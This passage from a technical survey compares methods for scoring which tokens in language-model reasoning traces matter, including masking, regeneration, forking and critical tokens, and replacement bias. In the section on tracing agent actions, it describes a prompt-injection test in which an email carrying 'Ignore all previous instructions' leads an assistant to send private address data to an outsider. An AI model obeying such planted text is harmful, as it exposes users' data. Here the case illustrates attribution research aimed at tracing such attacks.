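Khandoga and colleagues reduce the computation by masking fewer, larger pieces. Their software searches each solution for arithmetic expressions, intermediate calculations and sentence boundaries, and selects at most ten spans. They estimate this takes 5 to 10 extra runs per solution, compared with 200 to 500 for masking each token separately. Training still took 32% to 74% longer, depending on the model.

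They measure the effect on the answer a that the solution gave. With x for the question, r for the reasoning and r₋ₛ for the reasoning with span s masked, the score is

D(s) = log P(a | x, r₋ₛ) − log P(a | x, r)

A negative D means the mask made the answer less likely. If the answer has several tokens, its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

The placeholder is a padding token repeated until it is as long as the span. Transformers use the position of every token, so deleting a seven-token span would move all the later tokens seven places earlier. Any change in the answer could then come from the lost content or from the shift. Keeping the length equal rules out the shift, but a row of padding in the middle of a sentence is an unnatural input that can itself affect the model. Wei and colleagues delete each unit of text, so their scores include the effect of the shift.

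Khandoga and colleagues analysed 13,737 spans from 1,467 solutions to grade-school problems. Masking a span lowered the answer's log-probability in 96.5% of cases. The reported drop was over 500 for 10.9% of spans, between 200 and 500 for 30.4%, between 50 and 200 for 45.4%, and under 50 for 9.8%. Chains of equations appeared in 28.3% of the spans with drops over 500 and 2.5% of those with drops under 50. Longer spans tended to have larger drops (correlation 0.56), so part of a span's score reflects how much text the mask covers.

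For the remaining 3.5%, or 481 spans, masking made the answer more likely. Khandoga and colleagues call these spans distractors. Many are step headings or repeat facts from the question. Distractors were slightly more common in correct solutions (about 4.9% of spans) than in incorrect ones (3.2%). The researchers point out that 76.1% of distractors came from incorrect solutions and suggest a link between wordy reasoning and failure, but incorrect solutions contained 82.9% of all the spans. Masking a distractor raises the probability of whatever answer the model gave, so in an incorrect solution it makes the wrong answer more likely.

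### Drops too large to be log-probabilities

The reported drops are far too large to be in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, although the formula suggests that unit. In one worked example, the answer is 28, which takes one or two tokens, and masking a single span gives a drop of 806. In nats, this would mean the probability of "28" fell by a factor of about 10³⁵⁰. Even a model that spread its probability evenly over 150,000 tokens would give each one a log-probability of about −12.

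The distractors show even more clearly that the score can't be in nats. Masking the strongest one raised the score by 633. If that were in nats, the answer's log-probability before masking would have been −633 or lower, because a log-probability can't be higher than zero. The model would then have written an answer to which it gave a probability below 10⁻²⁷⁴.

Khandoga and colleagues state no other unit or scaling factor. If the values were in thousandths of a nat, a drop of 806 would cut the answer's probability to 45% of its original value, which is believable, but this unit is a guess. A constant factor would not affect the signs, the ranking of spans or the training weights, because the method rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 within each solution. But without knowing the factor, we can't tell from the cut-offs of 50, 200 and 500 how far the answer's probability fell.

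### When later text repeats the token

The first "12" in the pens example has a normalised score of only 0.004, although changing it to 13 and regenerating the rest lowered the probability of 17 by 0.57. The score is low because OAR-P measures only the direct effect, and this token affects the probability almost entirely through the second "12".

Li and colleagues describe a token with a score near zero as "counterfactually non-influential" for the outcome, which is right only if the later text would have been the same whichever token the model wrote. An early token whose content the model copied forward can score close to zero even if the whole solution depended on it. In training, such a token would get very little credit, although it is where a mistake would have entered.

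The solution with the answer 28 is an example of this. The problem is to find how many of 36 buffet dishes Oliver can eat if he avoids mango but can pick it out of two of the dishes.

| Span of the solution | Reported drop |
|---|---|
| Break down the problem step by step | 387 |
| Total number of dishes: 36 | 172 |
| Dishes with mango salsa: 3 | 211 |
| Fresh mangoes: 1/6 × 36 = 6 dishes | 806 |
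| Dishes with mango jelly: 1 | 183 |
| Total mango: 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 dishes | 646 |
| Oliver can pick mango out of: 2 | 148 |
| Final: 36 − 10 + 2 = 28 | 102 |
| Oliver can eat 28 dishes | 190 |

The calculation that produces 28 has the lowest score. Khandoga and colleagues explain that the subtraction is mechanical once the number of mango dishes is known. The model could also be copying the 28 from the next line, which repeats it. Copying can't explain the whole table, though, because the "6" in the highest-scoring span also reappears two lines later, and the opening phrase has the third-highest score despite containing no facts about the problem. Some of these scores probably reflect the padding's effect on the model.

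The average scores are ambiguous in the same way. Spans in the first third of a solution had a mean drop of 201, compared with 270 in the middle and 233 at the end. Early spans might score low because the model had already carried their content forward, or because many of them restate the question, which the model can still read.

Long conversations with AI agents show the problem more clearly, because the model often summarises earlier material. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) call this problem provenance collapse in *Tokengeist*. In one of their examples, an airline agent tells a customer that travel insurance will cover a full refund. The claim rests on the customer's health reason and an insurance record, which the agent had combined into a decision several turns earlier. A single attribution pass over the conversation scored the message just before the claim highest, even though that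 message confirmed the cancellation and didn't mention insurance.

Their remedy is to repeat the attribution at each step. The software finds the turns that the claim depends on, then the turns that those depend on, and continues until it reaches a user or system message. Across four models, this raised the share of true sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%. Most of the scoring methods they tried read attention weights or compare the similarity of texts, and only one measures the effect of ablation, so these results are indirect evidence about masking. Language models produced the reference answers, and people checked a sample. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes a related method, FlashTrace, that passes the credit received by intermediate tokens back to earlier ones for a limited number of steps.

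Masking can reveal the copying if we look at more than the final answer. Wei and colleagues record how each deletion changes the log-probability of every later unit of the trace. Each deletion takes one run of the model, so the number of runs still grows only in proportion to the number of units. In the pens example, blanking the first "12" should make the second "12" much less likely at its position, which would expose a link that the answer's probability hides. We would then have one score for the effect of the first "12" on the second, and another for the effect of the second on the answer. These scores show that the model relied on the first "12" when it wrote the second, but not what it would have written instead, so we can't add them to get a total effect.

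### Swapping the first word of a trace

Early tokens can keep their influence even when the later text stays fixed. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three small reasoning models whose traces tend to be long when they start with "Okay" or "Alright" and short when they start with "First" or "To". They changed only the first token of existing traces, kept the text that followed up to position 50, 100, 150 or 200, and let the model continue from there.

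The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens the models wrote after position 200 on grade-school mathematics problems.

| Model | Long opening kept | Changed to "First" | Short opening kept | Changed to "Okay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 1,461 | 525 | 48 | 510 |
| Qwen 7B | 1,019 | 347 | 43 | 75 |
| Llama 8B | 1,348 | 666 | 47 | 235 |

The last two columns cover only traces that started with a short opening and still ran past 200 tokens. For the smallest model, that left 165 of the 500 questions. Most of these traces were almost finished, so a few hundred extra tokens look like a large increase.

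Each swap moved the length of the reasoning towards what is typical of the new opening. The mismatch between the new word and the fixed text might disturb the model, but if that were the main cause of the change, we would expect both swaps to push the length in the same direction. Accuracy on these problems changed by only about three percentage points at most, so a score based on the answer alone would have been low for the first token despite its large effect on length. On programming problems the effect on length was weaker, with long traces shortening by 5% to 13%.

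Liu and colleagues then ran the model on the same later text with each opening and compared the next-token probabilities at every position to find where the first token still made a difference. On the mathematics problems, the most affected 10% of positions accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference. These positions also tended to give more attention to the first token. When the researchers blocked that attention at the most affected positions during generation, the gap in length between outputs starting with "First" and those starting with "Okay" shrank by 51% to 96%. Blocking it at every third position changed more positions but had less effect. The pattern was less consistent on programming problems, where blocking it at every third position worked better for two of the three models.

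The opening word seems to affect the models at a few points much later in the trace. Unlike the first "12" in the pens example, "Okay" has no later copy that could replace it, so the model's output can still depend on it 199 tokens later. Masking undercounts early tokens when something else carries their content, not simply because they are early.

### Tracing an agent's action

When an agent sends an email or issues a refund, the text before that action includes user messages, stored memories, tool results and the agent's own reasoning. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a two-stage method for finding which parts of this history led to an action, whether or not the action was a mistake. They call this task agentic attribution.

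The first stage shows the model the history one component at a time. After each component Cᵢ, it records the log-probability of the action a that the agent eventually took, and calculates the gain:

gᵢ = log P(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log P(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁)

In the second stage, the researchers score each sentence in the components with high gains. The "drop" is the fall in the action's log-probability when they delete the sentence. The "hold" is the action's log-probability given that sentence alone, minus its log-probability given the whole history up to that component. The sum tends to be high for sentences that are both needed for the action and enough to prompt it.

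In one test, a user asked an assistant to read an email about a project. The email contained a hidden instruction to send private address data to an outsider, and the assistant obeyed. The first stage identified the tool result containing the email, and the second identified the sentence beginning "Ignore all previous instructions". In another test, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The highest gain came from an earlier message in which the user reported that an expensive laptop had paid for itself.

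Unlike OAR-P, this method cuts off the history after the component under test, so a later copy of an early sentence can't hide that sentence's effect. In the pens example, we would stop after "3 × 4 = 12." and compare the probability of 17 with and without that sentence. The drawback is that we measure an action's probability at a point where the model might not have been about to act, so a low probability may only mean that the action comes too early.

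The gains also depend on order. A component that repeats earlier information should add little, so credit shifts towards the first source, which is the opposite of what happens in fixed text. But a restatement can still gain a lot if it puts the information in a more useful form. In a delivery scenario, a user reported a rainstorm, and the agent then updated its memory to show heavy rain and a high risk level. The agent was instructed to use the risk level to decide where to leave the package, and the memory update had the highest gain.

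Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight agent runs of their own design. Five people marked the sentences most likely to have caused each action, and the researchers kept only those that all five had chosen. The top-ranked sentence was one of these 94% of the time with drop and hold combined, against 81% for ordinary leave-one-out. These percentages correspond to 15 and 13 out of 16, a difference of only two cases. They measure agreement with people's judgement of what should have mattered, which may differ from what influenced the model.

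## Replacing a token and letting the model write on

To measure a token's total effect by regeneration, we keep the trace before it, force a different token in its place, and let the model write on many times. We then compare the decisions in these rollouts with those in rollouts from the original token. In the pens example, we keep "3 × 4 =" and force "14" where the model wrote "12". The table gives invented results for 100 rollouts from each token.

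| Token after "3 × 4 =" | Rollouts ending in 17 | Ending in 19 | Ending in another number |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12" (original) | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| "14" (forced) | 25 | 70 | 5 |

The chance of 17 falls from 0.95 to 0.25, because the model usually carries the wrong product forward, as it did with "13". Blanking the same token while keeping the later text fixed lowered the chance by only 0.01. The starting chance is 0.95, compared with 0.97 in the fixed-text test, because the model now writes the later text again and sometimes makes a mistake.

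The score depends on which token is used as the replacement. Forcing "13", for example, left the chance of 17 at 0.40. The replacement's probability also matters. If the model gives "12" a probability of 0.99, it will almost never write "14" unless forced to. The answer then depends heavily on this token, even though the model had little chance of switching to a different answer at this point. Definitions of an important token differ mostly in how much weight they give to the replacement's effect on the answer and to its probability.

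### Forking Paths Analysis

In December 2024, Bigelow and colleagues looked for what they called forking tokens, the places where a model could easily have gone another way. Their method, Forking Paths Analysis, starts from a greedily decoded answer. At each position, they took up to ten of the most probable next tokens, kept those with a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second model, Google's Gemini Flash, extracted the final answer from every continuation.

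Let o(t, w) be the decision distribution after token w at position t, and p(w) the probability of that token. The distribution just before the model chooses is the weighted average

o(t) = Σ p(w) o(t, w)

Comparing o(t, w) between tokens shows how much the outcome depends on a single token choice, and following o(t) along the trace shows how the decision develops. This method would find no fork at the first "12" in the pens example, because "14" is far below the 5% cut-off.

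The published formula also weights each continuation by its own probability. This weighting is correct for a sum over every possible continuation, but a random sample already contains more of the likely ones. Applying the weights to 30 samples would let a few continuations dominate the estimate.

To find sudden shifts, the researchers reduced o(t) at each position to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the answer. They then fitted straight lines to this series, using a statistical model to estimate where one line ended and the next began. They counted a trace as having a change point if at least one break was more than nine times as probable as none. Reducing the distribution to a distance can hide a fork. If a model starts out evenly split between A and B, certainty about A and certainty about B are equally far from the start, so a switch from one to the other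 would not change the distance.

Change points also describe only the path the model took. An alternative that would have led somewhere else hardly affects o(t) if it was fairly unlikely, but such alternatives add up over a long trace. Bigelow and colleagues measured this with survival analysis, a technique from medical statistics. The hazard h(t) is the total probability, at position t, of the alternatives whose decision distribution is further than a set threshold from that of the original token. The survival rate is the chance of getting through the whole trace without sampling any of them:

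S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

With a hazard of only 1% at each of 100 tokens, the survival rate is 37%. (The formula in the paper is one minus the product of the hazards. That quantity can never fall, whereas the paper's survival curves do, so it is probably a slip.)

They ran the analysis on GPT-3.5, with about 30 questions for most tasks. The survival rates below use a threshold of 0.6. For a question with two possible answers, this means a shift of at least 42 percentage points.

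| Task | Traces with a change point | Mean survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (tracking a coin) | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of names) | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k (grade-school mathematics) | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze (writing a story to one of two endings) | 7% | 0.27 |

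The coin task shows why both measures are needed. The decision distribution never shifted suddenly along the greedy path, but on average the model had about an 80% chance of sampling at least one token that would have shifted the distribution a lot.

Some forks were where a reader would expect them. One HotpotQA question required the name of an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model reached the name. It then wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin", and nearly every rollout from that point ended in Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. The model's confidence in its final answer was about 40% at the first token and close to 100% at the last, so a researcher who looked only at the end would have missed the earlier uncertainty.

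In a physics question, the model wrote an equation that comes to 8.9, the correct answer, and then stated the result as 9.8. For the first digit of that result, the token "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. In a mathematics problem about electricity use, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the model opened a bracket after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by". Both answers are wrong, and the first is exactly seven times the second, so the bracket may have affected whether the model multiplied by the number of days in a week.

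Many of the change points in AQuA, MMLU and LastLetter came near the end of the trace. Some of these may only mark the token where the model states its answer, and so give little evidence about the reasoning before it.

### Getting by with fewer rollouts

Forking Paths Analysis used about a million tokens per trace. *Forking Fast*, from August 2026, uses fewer by relying on a pattern in the results. The decision distribution stays flat or drifts slowly over long stretches and changes sharply at only a few forks. Much of the variation between neighbouring tokens in the earlier work was noise from small samples.

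The method first uses a change-point algorithm to divide the trace into segments. Within each segment, it pools the answers from neighbouring positions, giving more weight to closer ones. It never pools across segments because that would blur the fork. Finally, it tunes its settings by checking how well some of the rollouts predict the rest.

The researchers tested smoothing on 100 exam questions and two 8-billion-parameter models, using 200 rollouts per alternative as the reference. For the model they tested at every token, smoothing 5 rollouts per alternative was as accurate as using 22 times as many without smoothing. The multiple fell to 7.3 with 30 rollouts and 1.6 with 100.

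The savings are smallest at tokens with high importance scores. At forks that moved at least 20 percentage points of probability, the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones. Skipping positions is also risky near forks. With 30 rollouts per alternative, the error there rose from 0.067 when the researchers tested every fourth token to 0.159 when they tested every sixteenth and effectively missed the fork.

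Predicting a token's effect without any rollouts would save more compute. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether a model's activations contain the information needed to do this. They took 500 mathematics problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved in two to six of eight attempts, and picked one uncertain position in a trace for each problem. At that position, they sampled 128 rollouts from every token with a probability of at least 1%.

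The best and worst candidates at a position differed by 7.3 percentage points of accuracy on average. This gap could be due to chance, because five equally good candidates that each succeeded half the time would show a gap of about 10 points. A linear probe gives better evidence that the candidates really differ. The probe is a simple formula that predicts a candidate's relative success from the activations at its position. On problems it had not seen, the best probe correctly ranked pairs of candidates with clearly different measured success about 59% of the time. Ranking them by token probability was correct 51% of the time, and guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

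They then let a probe choose the token at up to 64 uncertain positions per trace, on 100 new problems. Accuracy rose 4.3 points, from 50.2% to 54.5% (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 8.3 points). Choosing at random among the plausible tokens gave 51.8%, so the probe may account for only part of the gain. A ranking that is right 59% of the time is not accurate enough to replace rollouts, but it suggests that the model's activations already weakly reflect where a token will lead.

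### Tokens that ruin a solution

In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) looked for the point where a wrong solution became unrecoverable. They sampled 64 rollouts after every token. They defined a critical token as the first one after which no rollout reaches the right answer and every later token has a success rate below 5%. In their main example, no rollout succeeded after the model wrote "owed", but replacing it with an alternative such as "paid" made a correct answer much more likely.

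All 100 wrong solutions to harder mathematics problems contained a critical token, as did 99 of 100 wrong solutions to grade-school problems. This is not very surprising, because a solution's chance of success is practically zero once it has stated a wrong answer. Some token must be the first to lower the chance to that level.

In their more informative replacement test, they banned the critical token and had the model choose another. About 30% of single attempts then succeeded, and with 64 attempts the model solved over 90% of the problems. In 65% of the solutions to grade-school problems and 87% of the solutions to harder problems, the critical token differed from the token that human annotators had marked as the error. On the harder problems, it came before the marked error in 56 cases and after it in 31. In those 31 cases, the model could still have recovered for a while after making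 the error.

Requiring zero success can pick out the wrong token. If one token cuts the chance of success from 70% to 5% and a later one cuts it from 5% to zero, only the later one counts as critical. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead look for "cliff tokens", which lower the measured chance of success by more than 10 percentage points plus a margin for sampling error. They applied this method to seven small models and 230 mathematics problems, with 64 rollouts per token, which took 4,047 hours on A100 GPUs.

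In one trace, a model had to factorise 1,092 and wrote a second 7 where it needed a 3. Its chance of success collapsed at that token. To test such tokens more generally, the researchers took wrong solutions and sampled new rollouts from just before and just after the first such collapse. For Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school problems, 60% of rollouts from before the collapse succeeded, compared with 23% from after it.

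Of the 358 traces with at least one cliff, 32.4% still ended in the right answer. One of these had two cliffs, neither of them where the model made its arithmetic error. The chance of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at the first cliff and from 0.44 to 0.16 at the second, then rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic.

### Comparing a token with the model's own alternatives

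Rollouts from just before a token will often contain that same token again, which hides part of its effect. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, correct for this with a measure they call counterfactual token value. It is the success rate after the token minus the success rate if the model had picked something else:

Δ = Q − Q′

Here Q is the success rate after the token, and Q′ is the average success rate over the other tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. If the token has probability p, the success rate before the model chooses is

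V = pQ + (1 − p)Q′

Subtracting V from Q gives Q − V = (1 − p)(Q − Q′), so

Δ = (Q − V) / (1 − p)

They estimate Q and V from 256 rollouts each. For the first "12" in the pens example, with "14" as the only alternative, Q is 0.95, Q′ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, so V is 0.943. The before-and-after difference, Q − V, is 0.007. Dividing it by 1 − p, which is 0.01, gives the full effect, Q − Q′, of 0.70.

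In practice, this division would fail for such a token. The sampling error in Q − V would be about 0.019, and dividing by 0.01 would turn that into 1.9, on a scale that runs from −1 to 1. When the model is nearly certain of a token, it's better to force the alternatives and sample from them directly. Cheng and colleagues used the measure to study reinforcement learning. Tokens that became more probable in training had higher values than those that became less probable, in both successful and failed solutions. The gap was widest among roughly the 40% of tokens with the highest entropy.

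The same algebra suggests that some of the cliff tokens are probably false alarms. Ko and colleagues classify a cliff as deterministic if the model gave the token a probability above 0.99. These make up 9% to 48% of all cliffs, depending on the model. Rollouts from before such a token contain it more than 99% of the time, so the token can't lower the true chance of success by more than one percentage point. But a token counts as a cliff only if the measured drop is at least 18 points. The drops measured at deterministic cliffs are therefore probably due to sampling error or some technical difference between the runs. This would also help explain why these cliffs were less useful than others for training models.

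The flip test needs far fewer rollouts. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025) start from a correct solution, replace a token with the model's second choice and then with its third, and let the model finish each version greedily. The token is critical only if both versions end in a wrong answer. For one model, running the positions in parallel cut the time for 1,000 solutions from 13.3 hours to half an hour.

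Across five models, 6.7% to 11.6% of tokens in solutions to grade-school problems were critical. Numbers made up over 80% of these critical tokens for one model and over 50% for another. Entropy hardly distinguished critical tokens from the rest, with averages of 0.196 and 0.211 for Qwen2.5-7B. That model averaged 59.2% on 11 mathematics benchmarks after training only on its critical tokens, compared with 52.8% after training on all tokens.

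The flip test sets no minimum probability for replacement tokens, so it can force a token that the model would almost never write. It also generates only one greedy continuation per replacement, so it can't distinguish a token that always ruins the answer from one that does so slightly more often than not.

The table applies all five definitions to the first product in the pens example. In the second column, the model wrote "12" as usual. In the third, it sampled the unlikely "14" and ended with a wrong answer.

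| Definition | The model wrote "12" | The model wrote "14" |
|---|---|---|
| Forking token | No fork, because no alternative reaches 5% | Can't happen with greedy decoding |
| Critical token | Doesn't apply to a correct solution | Not critical, because 25% of rollouts recover |
| Cliff token | No cliff (0.943 to 0.95) | Cliff (0.943 to 0.25) |
| Counterfactual token value | +0.70 | −0.70 |
| Flip test | Critical if the second and third choices both fail | Doesn't apply to a wrong solution |

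### Do later steps follow a changed number?

A drop in accuracy shows that a token matters, but not that the model uses it the way the text suggests. A wrong number might just disrupt the model's later reasoning. If the model calculates with the number, we should be able to predict the new answer from it, as we can predict 19 from "14".

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, ran this test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that they had trained on long multiplication and on finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. They replaced one number in the model's written working with a random number of the same length, deleted everything after it and let the model finish. They counted the intervention as successful only if the model's output matched what the procedure should give with the altered number.

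In one case, the model was multiplying 8,493 by 7. The researchers changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, and the model wrote 59,471 instead of 59,451, which is the answer the altered carry implies. Interventions often succeeded on both tasks, though less often on multiplication.

The most common reason for failure was a shortcut. When the model was multiplying 7,967 by the digit 1, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit of the working changed as it should, but the model still gave the product as 7,967 followed by the right number of zeros. It had apparently copied the number instead of assembling the result from the digits it had written, so those digits had no effect on the result.

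The model had learned a fixed procedure from examples in a single format, so it was unlikely to check or correct its working. A general reasoning model may correct an error such as "3 × 4 = 14". A low success rate in this test could then mean either that the model ignored the number or that it corrected it.

### Calculation or planning

*Thought Anchors* gives the clearest evidence that the effect researchers choose to measure can determine which parts of a trace look important. Calculations scored highest when Bogdan and colleagues forced the model to answer early, but plans and expressions of doubt scored highest when they had it regenerate the rest of the trace. They used 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

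To force an answer, they cut the text off just before and just after each sentence, added "Therefore, the final answer is" at each point, and sampled 100 answers from each. They then computed the KL divergence between the two sets of answers. Forcing an answer removes the later text, while fixed-text ablation preserves it, but with either method the sentence can't affect the decision by changing what the model writes next.

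For regeneration, Bogdan and colleagues sampled 100 rollouts starting before each sentence and 100 starting after it. In many of the rollouts that started before the sentence, the model wrote much the same sentence again, a problem Cheng and colleagues correct for with single tokens. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the rollouts in which the new sentence had a different meaning, according to a text-similarity model.

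One trace shows why the two scores disagree. The model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. Its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply in sentence 13, when the model started to convert the number to decimal.

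Forced answers did not reveal this turning point, presumably because the model had not yet done the conversion and had no basis for answering 19. The calculations that produced 19 came later, when the model was already likely to do them. A researcher can look at those calculations to find where the model got the number, but sentence 13 is a better place to look for why this trace succeeded and others failed.

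The flip test also lets the model write on, but most of the tokens it finds are numbers rather than parts of plans. The two studies used different models and problems, but the choice of replacement probably explains much of the difference in results. Bogdan and colleagues replaced sentences only with ones the model wrote itself, and a model that repeats a calculation will usually get the same result. Ruan and colleagues forced the model's second and third choices of token, which after "3 × 4 =" are almost certain to be wrong numbers.

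## What is put in the token's place, and how the model reacts to it

An importance score compares two texts, so its meaning depends on what replaces the token. In the pens example, with the later text kept fixed, blanking the second "12" lowered the probability of 17 by 0.04, and changing it to "13" lowered that probability by 0.72. If the model had given "12" a probability of 0.99 at that point and "13" the remaining 0.01, averaging over both tokens in those proportions would give 17 a probability of 0.99 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.963, a drop of about 0.007. The largest of these three scores for the same token is about a hundred times the smallest.

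### What "absent" can mean

| Replacement | Comparison text | Other influences on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The neighbouring tokens close the gap | Later tokens change position, and the remaining words may mean something new |
| Padding, mask or "unknown" token | The gap stays visible | The model may never have met such a gap |
| Blocked attention | The token stays, but later positions can't read it | The model may never have met a hidden position in mid-text |
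| Zero or averaged embedding | A list of numbers that matches no real token | The numbers may still suggest some tokens more than others |
| Second most probable token | The model's runner-up | The runner-up may be a synonym at one position and an error at another |
| Average over the alternatives | What the model would typically have written | The original token may dominate the average |

Deleting a token can leave text that makes a new claim. For example, deleting "not" from "51 is not prime" leaves a false statement in the trace. If a model writes 125 as three single-digit tokens, deleting the middle one leaves 15. Deletion also shifts every later token to an earlier position, which is why Khandoga and colleagues fill the gap with padding of equal length.

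Replacing a token with a placeholder keeps the other tokens in their original positions. How unusual an input the placeholder is depends on the model's training. BERT, an older model that processes a whole sentence at once, was trained to fill in gaps marked with a mask token, so a masked word is a normal input for it. Models that generate text one token at a time usually have no such training, and the software normally keeps padding tokens from affecting their output.

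In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared how accurately film-review classifiers performed with several replacements for removed words. With BERT, accuracy was up to 10.45 percentage points lower when they set the words' embeddings to zero than when they used the mask token. With RoBERTa, it was up to 4.72 points lower when they deleted the words than when they blocked attention to them. For models not trained on ablated inputs, they recommend using the mask token or blocking attention. Such training made all the replacements much less disruptive, but it also changes the model being explained.

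An averaged embedding is the mean of the embeddings of many tokens. An average over number tokens may still indicate that a number stood there, but not which one. An average over the whole vocabulary removes more information, but the result may be unlike anything the model has processed.

Li and colleagues use a padding token for their scores and acknowledge that it may make the input differ from the text the model normally handles. To check the scores, they use a version of the flip test that replaces each token only with the model's second most likely token. This replacement is a real token, but how much it changes the meaning varies from place to place. The replacement for "So" after "3 × 4 = 12." might be "Therefore", which changes nothing, while the replacement for "12" is probably a wrong number. "12" would then score higher than "So" partly because its replacement differs more from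 the original.

### Averaging over the alternatives

Instead of choosing one replacement, a researcher can try all the plausible ones and weight each by its probability. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, proposed this for text classifiers. With x₋ᵢ for the text without token i, the probability of decision Y in the token's absence is

P(Y | x₋ᵢ) = Σ P(v | x₋ᵢ) P(Y | x₋ᵢ, v)

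The sum runs over every token v that could fill the gap. The first factor is the probability of v in that place, which Kim and colleagues get from BERT. The second is the classifier's output with v inserted. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, so they skip those with a probability below 0.00001 and rescale the remaining probabilities.

Their opening example is the review "It's also, clearly, great fun." The classifier gives it a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, so the odds of a positive review fall from about 47 to 1 to about 8 to 1, even though the comma has no bearing on whether the film is good. Replacing the comma with "a" leaves the probability at 0.977. Replacing it with "not" lowers the probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 there, so it hardly affects the average.

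Across 500 reviews, words that people had labelled neutral scored 0.053 on average with this method and 0.175 with the padding token. The labels describe the words' meaning rather than their effect on the classifier, but the much higher score is still a reason to distrust the padding token.

The method needs some adjustment for generated tokens. BERT reads the text on both sides of the gap, so given "3 × 4 = __. So the pens cost 12", it would almost certainly put "12" back, and the score would be close to zero. The model's own next-token probabilities depend only on the earlier text, so they allow other numbers. But fixed-text ablation keeps the later text unchanged, so a plausible replacement can produce an implausible trace, such as "3 × 4 = 14. So the pens cost 12". Regeneration avoids this by letting the model write a continuation that fits the new token.

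The drop above is only 0.007 because the average also includes the original token. Cheng and colleagues' correction leaves that token out and gives 0.72 again.

### When the blank itself moves the answer

The comma example illustrates missingness bias, a shift in a model's output caused by removing part of the input in an unnatural way. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) studied it in image classifiers. Blacking out parts of a picture pushed predictions towards unrelated classes and interfered with the classifier's use of the visible parts. The resulting explanations from LIME, a popular ablation-based method, were indistinguishable from random ones.

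Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unusual edited text is for Gemma-2b, a small model that generates text one token at a time. They changed the 10% to 50% of tokens in film reviews that various scoring methods ranked highest. They counted an edited review as abnormal if the model gave it a lower probability than it gave 99% of the originals. They tested the ordinary instruction-following model and a version fine-tuned (trained further) to classify reviews. The ranges in the table cover three scoring methods.

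| Replacement | Abnormal to the ordinary model | Abnormal to the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 20–81% | 0.3–2.3% |
| "Unknown" token | 97–100% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Mask token | 93–99% | 0–0.5% |
| Blocked attention | 63–81% | 0–0.1% |
| Words chosen by an editor model | 1–11% | 0.4–2.0% |

A review full of "unknown" markers will look improbable regardless of its effect on the decision, so these figures don't measure how far the answer moved. A trace with one changed token in thousands would also look much less improbable. But the choice of replacement did affect conclusions about the ordinary model. When the researchers ranked the scoring methods by how few tokens had to be changed to flip the decision, the rankings agreed well across the three editor models and poorly across the other replacements. The editors all had similar training, which may explain some of that agreement.

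For the fine-tuned model, every replacement looked normal and the rankings agreed. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute this to fine-tuning weakening a model's general knowledge of what ordinary text looks like. A replacement that works well in a specialised classifier may therefore work badly in a general model, and most reasoning traces come from general models.

### Correcting the output instead of the input

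In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (March 2026) propose leaving the placeholder in and correcting the model's output. Following earlier work, they measure the bias by counting how often the model chooses each answer on clean and ablated inputs, then computing the KL divergence between the two sets of frequencies. For example, if a model chooses each of four options 25% of the time on clean inputs, and ablation changes this to 50%, 20%, 15% and 15%, the bias is about 0.15.

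Their correction, MCal, takes the model's raw scores for the possible answers, z, and computes new ones:

R(z) = Wz + b

Here W is a square table of weights and b a list of constants, so a question with four options needs only 20 numbers. They fit these numbers on pairs of clean and ablated inputs, so that the corrected output for the ablated input matches the model's choice on the clean one. The model doesn't change. Because the correction is linear, the fitting software can't get stuck in an inferior local solution.

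For text, they replaced between 0% and 90% of the words in medical exam questions with the string "UNKWORDS" and gave the questions to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They fitted a separate correction for each share of replaced words. The table shows the average bias on two question sets, MedQA and MedMCQA.

| Method | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder with no correction | 0.161 | 0.189 |
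| Dropping the words | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Blocking attention to the words | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| Retraining the model on ablated text | 0.170 | 0.152 |
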